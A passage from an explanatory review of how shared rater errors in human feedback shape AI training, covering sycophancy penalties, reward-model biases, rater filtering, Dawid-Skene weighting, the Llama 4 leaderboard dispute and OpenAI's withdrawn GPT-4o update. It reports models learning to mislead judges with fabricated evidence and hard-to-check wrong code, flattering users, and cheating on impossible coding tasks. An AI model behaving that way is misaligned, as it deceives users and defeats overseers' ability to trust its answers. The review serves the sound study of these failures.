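The prediction about direction held up, but the 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging style of the agreeing answers more than the agreement itself. They didn't control for length either. Some prompts contain no false belief. In one printed example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. They also didn't measure raters' bias, so the link between that bias and the reward rests on the theorem.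 OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's turn to flattery in 2025 to too much weight on short-term preference signals, which is consistent with the theorem but doesn't isolate the cause.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for this. They require that, on prompts with a false belief, the trained model agree no more often than the starting model did. Among all the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. It turns out to be the result of ordinary training with $\lambda$ points deducted from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief, where

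$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

and each $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing or correcting answers. The deduction brings the average weight of agreeing answers down to that of corrections, and it is zero if corrections already have the larger weight. The same method applied to the example with 40% cue-followers would deduct 0.32 points from wrong answers with a citation, and the model would then stay at 50% wrong however hard the developer trained it.

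The penalty keeps sycophancy at the starting model's level rather than reducing it. It also requires a program that recognises agreement, including implied agreement, and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Both are hard to get. Training will tend to exploit the program's mistakes, and on the hardest questions, telling which beliefs are false takes the same knowledge that non-expert raters lacked when they caused the problem.

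Computing a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt also takes too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. They didn't test it, but they point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. It is still unclear how much of the useful effect of RLHF remains under the penalty.

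### Answers that became more convincing without becoming more correct

In 2024, Wen and colleagues traced the process to its effect on human judges, using models with seven billion parameters, which was small even then. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, then chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve puzzles from APPS, a coding dataset. Groups of readers without time limits had established the correct answers for QuALITY, and the researchers checked each APPS program with an average of 34 tests.

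"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" used two reward models for QuALITY, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model for APPS, so the researchers imitated raters with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between raters' verdicts and true correctness.

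Then 35 freelancers judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes and the option of running their own tests. Correct verdicts earned them more money. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the raters' judgments did:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
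|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. On QuALITY, approval of these wrong answers rose from below one half to well above it. By Condorcet's theorem, adding raters to a majority vote would have made it more likely to reject a typical wrong answer from the starting model, but more likely to approve one from the trained model. These are averages, so the effect will have been reversed on some questions. On APPS, approval stayed just below one half.

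The raters' written reasons show some of what changed. The starting model often argued for a wrong answer inconsistently, or with invented evidence that made no sense. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and kept its argument consistent. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of fabricated statistics. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case the trained model's wrong program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but raters caught only the starting model's. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so less effort doesn't explain the result.

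As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose much less than it had with the imperfect reward. The imperfect reward therefore caused most of the earlier increase, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the imperfection came from the raters, because the researchers wrote the APPS rule themselves, and a learned reward model can have flaws that its raters didn't have.

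### Reward models add errors of their own

A reward model can favour a cue even if no rater follows it. If careful raters replace the cue-followers in the made-up crowd, everyone checks the content and is right 70% of the time. The answer with the citation is right in 80% of items, so raters choose it 62% of the time. A reward model that can recognise correct answers would add nothing for the citation. One that can't would add 0.49, because the citation is the only difference it can detect that predicts the raters' choice. That is more than the 0.46 added by a reward model that can recognise correct answers but learns from a crowd with 20% cue-followers.

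*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in real reward models. It studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to have more of one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The features correlated at −0.12 on average with people's choices, a mild dislike, but at +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

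Across all features, the reward models disagreed with the majority vote of the three people in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. They agreed with people much more closely about lists, and favored sycophancy to a similar degree. Large language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

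Part of the gap between people and reward models comes from how Bharadwaj and colleagues counted preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that reproduced this rate exactly would add about 0.18 points for jargon. But the researchers recorded only which version scored higher, not by how much, so this model would appear to prefer jargon in every pair where all else was equal. The result is still a practical concern because best-of-$N$ selection also picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of the margin.

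The test participants also liked jargon less than the training raters did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is isolated than in ordinary data, where answers also differ in other ways. For instance, training raters may have chosen some answers with jargon because those answers were better in other respects. A reward model that learns from those choices to favor jargon has learned an error the raters did not make.

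To fix this, they added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to show more of an unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose by about four or five points for lists and sycophancy, because the reward models had not overrated those features before and the new data overcorrected the models. A developer who uses this method has to know which features to look for and how much people mind them.

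A small amount of data can bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 72,000 comparisons and removed all those with lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs whose answers were identical except that only the preferred one had the formatting. Without added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. With about 100 added pairs (0.14% of the data), that rose to 71.5%, and with 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

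Language models trained with these reward models used more of the favoured formatting. The effect was strongest with methods that generate and score new answers throughout training, because the model can keep finding answers that exploit the bias. Even the reward model trained without formatted answers somewhat increased the use of bold text and lists, so deleting those answers wasn't enough. On unfiltered data, deleting them also removed 57% of the comparisons and produced a weaker reward model.

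Real raters rarely supply such pure examples, because the two answers they compare usually differ in many ways. The experiment therefore probably overstates what 100 ordinary votes for the same cue would do. But individual raters can contribute far more than 0.7% of a dataset. At Anthropic, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the comparisons, an average of 4% each. If the rest of the data contain little evidence about some feature, a reward model could learn to favour it from one prolific worker's consistent preference. Individual preferences like this would cancel out if the comparisons were spread evenly across a large crowd.

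### Errors that reviewers are least likely to see

Approval also shapes which errors are left after training. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on AI safety. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If people's approval is the training signal, training removes the errors that reviewers notice, because those lower the reward. Errors that reviewers overlook don't lower the reward, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

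Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and reviewers can spot ten of those errors. If training reduces the visible errors from ten to one and leaves the others unchanged, the model now makes 11 errors. It has improved a great deal, but reviewers now catch 9% of its errors instead of half. Someone who judges the model by the errors they find will think it is much better than it is.

Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment, but they cite evidence that current models still make frequent errors on hard tasks, such as Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. They accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch now, and are concerned about harder work later. They add that agents trained on the same reward model inherit its biases, so having them check one another's work would be like polling a crowd whose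 errors are highly correlated. In most fields, later experiments or practical use would eventually expose the mistake, but a mistaken judgment that an AI system is safe might come to light only after people have deployed it.

By Shapira and colleagues' formula, concentration makes a hidden error more common only if answers that contain it tend to score higher. Answers with invented statistics might, because the statistics make them look well supported. An error that reviewers can't see and that doesn't affect the score stays about as frequent as before. The argument is therefore strongest for errors that make an answer more persuasive and weaker for slips that nobody notices.

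Reviewers who had no part in the training data can catch the hidden errors only if their blind spots differ from those of the original raters. Wen and colleagues had freelancers judge QuALITY answers. These freelancers had not cast the Chatbot Arena votes behind one of the reward models, but they still approved 70% of the wrong answers that it helped to produce.

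## Why do quality checks and public votes leave shared errors in place?

Developers usually check their raters. They may drop those who often disagree with the others, mix in gold questions whose answers they already know, or look for raters who contradict themselves. Public leaderboards rely more on collecting a very large number of votes. These methods work well against random error, but some make shared error worse.

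In the made-up crowd from earlier, 40% of raters are cue-followers, the careful raters are right 70% of the time, and the right answer has the citation in 80% of items.

### Filtering by agreement

A large crowd of this kind sides with the citation on every item, so a cue-follower always agrees with the crowd. A careful rater agrees with the crowd 70% of the time when the citation is on the right answer, and 30% of the time, by mistake, when it is on the wrong answer. The citation is on the right answer for 80% of items, so the careful rater's overall agreement rate is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. A developer who keeps only raters with at least 75% agreement will remove the careful raters and keep the cue-followers.

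The filter would look successful because the remaining raters agree perfectly and a single rater's accuracy rises from 74% to 80%. Accuracy rises because cue-followers do better than careful raters on this mix of items. But accuracy on the misleading items falls from 42% to zero. Being correct added 0.60 points to an answer's reward score before filtering and adds nothing afterward, because no remaining rater's choice depends on correctness.

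The same filter can also make a correct majority vote wrong. If 20% of raters are cue-followers, the majority of a large crowd is right on every item. Cue-followers match that majority 80% of the time and careful raters 70%, so a 75% threshold again leaves only the cue-followers, who are wrong on every misleading item.

Comparing raters in pairs doesn't help either. Two cue-followers always agree, a careful rater and a cue-follower agree on 62% of items, and two careful raters agree on only 58%, because each makes their own mistakes. Statistical estimates of reliability based only on agreement have the same problem. OpenAI's 75% cutoff for InstructGPT was safer because it measured agreement with the researchers, but it works only if the researchers don't follow the same cue.

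Some developers filter items instead of raters. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, developers commonly drop or downweight items on which raters disagree a lot. In the example, the vote splits 82 to 18 where the citation helps and 58 to 42 where it misleads, so a rule against close votes removes the misleading items. Every remaining majority label is right, but the right answer now has the citation in every pair, so the data can no longer separate the value of being right from the value of having a citation.

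### Gold questions

If a developer draws gold questions at random from ordinary items, cue-followers score 80% and careful raters score 70%. If the developer instead chooses items with a clear majority, because those seem the least disputable, following the citation gives the gold answer on every item and cue-followers score 100%.

The order reverses on gold questions where the cue misleads, with cue-followers scoring 0% and careful raters 70%. Ten such questions are enough to tell the two types apart, because a careful rater has a 99.8% chance of getting at least three right. Anthropic's election pair would make a good question of this kind, because only the false answer cites a source.

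On a test made up entirely of misleading items, a rater who always picks the answer without a citation would score 100%, but would be right on only 20% of ordinary items. If the citation misleads on half of the gold questions, raters who always follow it and raters who always avoid it both score 50%, while careful raters still score 70%. Careful raters outscore those who always follow the citation only if it misleads on more than 30% of the gold questions.

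The developer also has to know which cue to test. Gold questions about citations won't expose raters who favor long answers or a confident tone, so each suspected cue needs its own questions. These questions have to be hard enough to fool non-experts, so the developer usually has to pay an expert at least once to supply the right answers.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Developers can also check raters without knowing the right answers, by showing them the same item twice, or two versions of it, and looking for conflicting judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should do this before pooling judgments, because people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion.

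The researchers tested the idea on two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer a given prompt. Both used a 100-point scale. The researchers used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

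The clearest cases are the 44 in PRISM where one person gave different scores to the same model's identical answers to identical prompts. These scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In PluriHarms, one rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and the same request in different words at 0.

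Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to find out whether inconsistency affects the combined verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme doesn't help predict the rater's scores. Raters with below-median ratios, whom they considered more consistent, scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other raters did.

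Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters who vote on whether each prompt is harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did, but they don't explain there which counts the 18.6% comes from. If it combines both, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11%. Using a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, and the researchers don't report how many.

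The 13-point gap is the more important result for shared error because the inconsistent raters leaned towards leniency as a group. Carelessness alone might have made their scores noisier, but not necessarily lower. However, no agreed standard of harm exists to show which group is closer to the truth.

The measure may also penalize good judgment. Someone who reads closely and gives 20 to a mild prompt about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one has a high variance within the theme, so they count as less consistent than someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. To the extent that this happens, the filter selects for people who react to the topic rather than the content.

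Checking raters by showing them the same comparison twice would also favor cue-followers. A cue-follower always makes the same choice, while a careful rater whose mistakes are random on each viewing repeats their choice only 58% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can be consistently wrong about what a question means, but they still recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items as a cheap way to find raters who answer at random. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering on consistency produces better reward models.

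### Using reward models to clean the labels

Developers can also compare raters' choices with the scores of existing reward models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic's public comparisons in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They took eight reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark and counted how many agreed with each choice. For 7% of the choices, no model agreed with the rater, and for another 19%, only one to three did.

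Three people then judged 160 of the comparisons again, with the added options of saying that both responses were good or both were bad. Among the labels that all eight models and at least two of the three people rejected, 64% were plain mistakes. In one comparison where all eight models rejected the label, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred a response that suggested talking with the dog and letting it tell you what it needs over one that recommended a large bed and toys. In other cases, both responses were harmful or irrelevant, and the original rater had to choose one.

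Yeh and colleagues used these findings to create a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. They reversed the labels that all eight models rejected and removed harmlessness comparisons whose labels only one to three models accepted. They kept other disputed comparisons because those often reflected differences in taste. GPT-4o then compared answers to 100 test prompts from a model trained on HH-Clean and a model trained on the original data. It rated the HH-Clean model's answers as at least as good 77% of the time.

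The cleaning clearly removed some careless errors, but the evidence of improvement is partly circular. A model trained on the original data predicted 72% of the choices in the original test set, while one trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% in the cleaned one. The committee had reversed some labels and removed others to make the cleaned test set, so the remaining choices may simply have been easier to predict. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, may also share preferences with the committee.

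A committee of reward models can detect only the errors that its members don't share. If raters choose a false answer because it has a citation, and all eight reward models also favor citations, the committee will classify the choice as reliable. If a careful rater chooses the true answer without the citation, the committee may reverse the choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored jargon and vagueness more than people did, so a committee may also reverse correct choices because of cues that people don't follow. Yeh and colleagues suggest that raters recheck any choice that the whole committee rejects. This is safer than automatic reversal, because a rater who checked the content can defend their choice.

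### Strain at work and shared AI tools

Raters might make the same errors because they read the same answer and have the same gaps in their knowledge. Two other proposed causes come from how raters work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain can shift many raters' preferences at once. They are concerned that people who label for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions, often for the same vendors and with the same incentives and monitoring, might come to prefer answers that offer quick and intense emotional validation.

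Suppose rested raters choose the more validating of two answers 45% of the time and strained raters 60%. If strained raters make half of the judgments, the validating answer wins 52.5% of comparisons and gets a reward about 0.1 points higher, even though rested raters slightly prefer the other answer. Agreement checks would probably miss this, since raters working under the same conditions would shift in the same direction.

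This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from ranking chatbot answers. They offer five testable predictions and an audit that outsiders could run on public models. But a model could be unusually validating for many reasons, so the audit can't establish that strained raters were one of them. A company that employs raters could run a stronger test by randomly assigning some to rank answers before a block of distressing material and others after it.

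The other proposed cause is that raters consult the same AI models, or models that make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the earlier formula, so a rater who asks all three models gets little more than one independent opinion.

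That figure probably overstates the models' shared bias. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who say 50% for every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% is the best possible estimate each time, because the same unpredictable outcomes determine both errors. Some of the 0.77 must come from this unpredictability.

Spiro also looked for signs that people's forecasts had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but once Spiro accounted for movement towards the true outcome, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its forecasters were also much more accurate than the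 models, so they had good reason to ignore them.

Non-expert raters have less reason to ignore an AI model's answer. The unusually similar scores of Recchia's freelancers are more direct evidence that a shared AI tool can lead people to make the same mistakes, but the experiment required them to see GPT-4's answers. It remains unclear how many paid raters consult AI models on their own and how often they follow the advice.

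### Arena's rankings with and without style

Public leaderboards have many more voters than any company has raters. By April 2025, LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, had passed three million votes on more than 400 models. The site's operators argue that the number and variety of voters protect the results. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used 16,038 votes from 6,120 people to test reward models. They explained that a large set of votes reduces individual noise and avoids overfitting to one person's preference.

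This argument works for random error and personal quirks. Frick and colleagues claim to have an "unbiased estimate of real-world human preference", which could be true even if people prefer false answers. They acknowledge that preference and correctness don't necessarily align. In their data, a baseline that judged answers by length alone matched 60% of human votes on hard prompts, while the best AI judges matched 69%. On questions with verifiable answers, the same baseline picked the correct response 46% of the time on average, slightly worse than chance. The two sets of prompts differ, and longer answers may be better for open-ended requests, but length predicted votes much better than it predicted correctness.

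LMSYS, which then ran the site, explains in *Does style matter?* (2024) how it tried to separate the two. The ordinary ranking comes from a logistic regression that predicts whether the left model won each vote. The regression has one variable per model, set to 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. The fitted coefficients are the Bradley-Terry scores.

Style control adds variables for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For a feature with value $f_A$ in one answer and $f_B$ in the other, the variable is a normalised version of

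$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

This measures the difference in proportion to the total, so a gap of 20 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to winning, and the model scores reflect what those features don't explain. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text.

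Controlling for all four features changed some models' ranks considerably. Several models can share a rank if their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | Rank, all prompts | With style control | Rank, hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
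| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Style control can correct for a preference that voters share if the operators measure the feature voters prefer. Suppose model A is always right and never cites a source, model B is always wrong and always cites one, and the voters are the crowd with 40% cue-followers. B wins 58% of the votes and leads by 56 points on Arena's scale. If the effect of a citation, estimated from votes on other models, is 0.92 in log-odds, a regression that includes citations puts A ahead by 104 points.

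The four features in LMSYS's first version didn't include citations, which Search Arena's voters later rewarded, so that version would have left B ahead. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) later added emoji count and the answer's emotional tone. Each extension deals with a cue that someone has already noticed.

Style control can also overcorrect. If longer answers are often better, for instance because they explain their reasoning, removing the effect of length also removes some credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomised trials to separate the two effects. Style control adjusts the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the same votes can still learn to favor length.

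The site also reports confidence intervals, which measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes. With 100 votes between A and B, the 95% interval for B's share would run from about 48% to 68%, so voters might actually prefer A. With 2,000 votes it would run from 56% to 60%, and the operators could be confident that voters prefer B, even though B is always wrong.

### The Llama 4 dispute and the expert ranking

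Developers who know what voters like can train for it. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena's leaderboard, where it did well. It differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released to the public. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced on Willison's blog, 2025).

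LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In them, the model consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena ranked the ordinary version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

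The two versions come from the same family, so the drop suggests that tuning for voters' preferences had a large effect on rank. It's unclear how much of that effect was due to style, since Meta may have changed other things. The entry didn't clearly break the rules. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Meta told The Verge that it had submitted a version optimised for chat and was experimenting with different variants. LMArena updated its policies to emphasise fair and reproducible evaluation. Clearer rules about which version a company may enter are useful, but a company could still tune its public version in the same way.

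In November 2025 LMArena introduced a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users, which its *Studying the Frontier* presents as a good way to tell the strongest models apart. The site also ranks models by occupation. People who ask about their own field are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so these rankings address the cause of the error more directly than style control does. But experts also ask questions they can't answer themselves, and then they may have to rely on the same cues as everyone else. LMArena still applied style control when it analysed the expert prompts.

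### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's posts also describe the checks it had run.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs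 signal.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the ones that checked the model's behaviour generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers, and patterns of use, so the same kind of feedback helped both to train the model and to approve it. If users reward flattery, testing the model on more of them measures that preference more precisely but doesn't correct for it.

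None of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy directly, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were working on related problems. Some of the experienced staff who tested the model by talking to it said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results from users and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

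The testers were useful because they compared the model with how OpenAI wanted it to behave, so their judgment did not depend on whether it pleased them in a short conversation. But it is hard to justify delaying a launch over a vague impression. According to the newsletter Interconnects, strange models are common in AI development, and it can be very difficult to work out what is wrong with them. A company that delayed a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might often do so for no good reason. Companies could learn how much weight these warnings deserve by recording which ones later prove right.

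The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and the restoration took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

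OpenAI also said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret. It may do less about flattery that people keep enjoying, and Cheng's participants were more willing to return to an AI that had taken their side.

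## Can weighting raters by reliability or confidence correct a shared error?

Developers can use agreement filters and gold questions to decide which raters to keep, or they can keep everyone and give some votes more weight than others. The classic method for setting the weights, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, needs no gold questions. It was designed for cases where several observers, such as clinicians assessing the same patients, record the same facts and sometimes disagree. It works well when raters err independently, but it can do worse than a plain majority vote when they share an error.

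### The Dawid-Skene method

The method estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together, by going back and forth between them:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out how often each rater gives each possible answer when a given answer is right.
3. Use those error rates to recompute the probability of each answer to each item.
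4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to chatbot comparisons. They note that each round makes the observed votes more probable under the estimates, but that the process may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

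When there are two possible answers and a rater has the same probability $p$ of being right whichever answer is correct, step 3 amounts to a weighted vote in which the rater's weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero.

Suppose Ana is right on 95% of comparisons, and Ben and Cleo on 60% each, all independently. The majority of the three is right 82% of the time. Measured against the majority's verdicts, Ana seems to be right 83% of the time and the other two 76%, so at first they can still outvote her. But each round of reweighting the votes and re-estimating reliability lowers the estimates for Ben and Cleo, and by the fifth Ana's vote outweighs theirs combined. With enough items, the estimates eventually settle at the true 95% and 60%, and the verdict is then always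 Ana's and right 95% of the time.

The information about who is good comes entirely from how often the raters agree. If two raters err independently and are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their agreement rate $a$ satisfies

$$2a - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Ana agrees with Ben on 59% of items and with Cleo on 59%, while Ben and Cleo agree on 52%. If $p$ is Ana's accuracy, these rates give $(2p-1)^2 = 0.18 \times 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81$, so $p$ is either 95% or 5%. Both solutions fit because swapping every rater's accuracy with their error rate leaves the agreement rates unchanged. Starting from the majority vote selects the 95% solution.

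Simple reliability scores can help much less than Dawid-Skene. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated people deciding whether a product belonged in a category. Dawid-Skene recovered the labels much better than a majority vote, but a running reliability score barely helped. Each person started with a weight of 1, gained 0.1 for agreeing with the consensus and lost 0.1 for disagreeing, up to a maximum of 2. Anyone who agrees more often than not drifts towards the maximum, so most people end up with about the same weight.

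### What a block of cue-followers does to the estimates

The agreement formula holds only if raters' errors are independent given the right answer. Two cue-followers agree on every item, so the formula gives $(2p-1)^2 = 1$ and scores them as perfect raters. In the made-up crowd with 40% cue-followers, the majority picks the answer with the citation. Judged against that majority, cue-followers look right 100% of the time and careful raters 62%, as under an agreement filter. The cue-followers then get all the weight, and the next round produces the same verdicts.

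A better starting guess wouldn't reliably solve this, because Dawid-Skene searches for the explanation that makes the votes most probable, which here is that the citation is always right. With four cue-followers and six careful raters, the votes on an average item are about 2.6 times as probable under that explanation as under the real answers and the raters' real accuracy.

The method can also spoil a majority vote that was right. Take 1,000 raters, of whom 20% are cue-followers. The majority is right on practically every item, so the first estimates of accuracy are correct. Reweighting the votes then has these results:

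| Verdict | Estimated accuracy of cue-followers | Estimated accuracy of careful raters | Right where the cue misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | not used | not used | 100% | 100% |
| First reweighting | 80% | 70% | 39% | 88% |
| Second reweighting | 92% | 65% | 0% | 80% |
| Third reweighting | 100% | 62% | 0% | 80% |

The weights in the first reweighting would be ideal if the raters were independent. But the 200 cue-followers always vote together, so the method counts one person's worth of evidence 200 times. This lowers the share of cue-followers that a very large crowd can tolerate from about 29% under majority vote to just under 20%. If the citation were on the right answer in 95% of items instead of 80%, cue-followers would get even more weight, and the limit would be about 10%. The more reliable cue would mislead on fewer items, but a smaller share of cue-followers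 would be enough to make the crowd wrong on them.

### Trusted labels and a model of the dependence

Expert labels can correct this, but, as with gold questions, only if they cover the right items. Labels on ordinary items would reproduce the 80% and 70% scores that decided the verdicts in the table. If the citation misleads on half of the expert-labeled items, cue-followers get no weight, and the careful raters decide every item. The developer then has to keep the weights fixed, because re-estimating them on ordinary items would restore the cue-followers' 80% score.

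The other repair is to model the source of the dependence. Developers usually record whether a rater chose the first or the second answer. If they instead record whether the rater chose the answer with the citation, Dawid-Skene can estimate each rater's error rate separately for items where the cited answer is right and items where it is wrong. A cue-follower chooses the cited answer every time in both cases, so their vote provides no evidence about which answer is right and has no effect. The careful raters' errors are independent given the right answer, so the method's assumption holds again.

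With a large crowd, votes recorded this way can also help show which answer is right. The answer without the citation gets about 42% of the votes when it is right and 18% when it is wrong. It loses in both cases, but the items fall into two groups by vote share, and a few expert labels from each would establish which group is which. This requires many votes on the same item, and most comparisons used for training have only one. The developer also has to know what the cue is. Raters who share an unrecorded habit, such as favouring a particular turn of phrase, would still look like excellent judges.

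### Reliability weights in language-model training

Huang and colleagues tested Dawid-Skene on two sets of real comparisons. One had 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The other had 11,824 comparisons with six judgments each but no record of who made them, so the team used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity. Their version estimates whether each comparison favours one answer, the other, or neither, and drops those that favour neither. It then gives more influence in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

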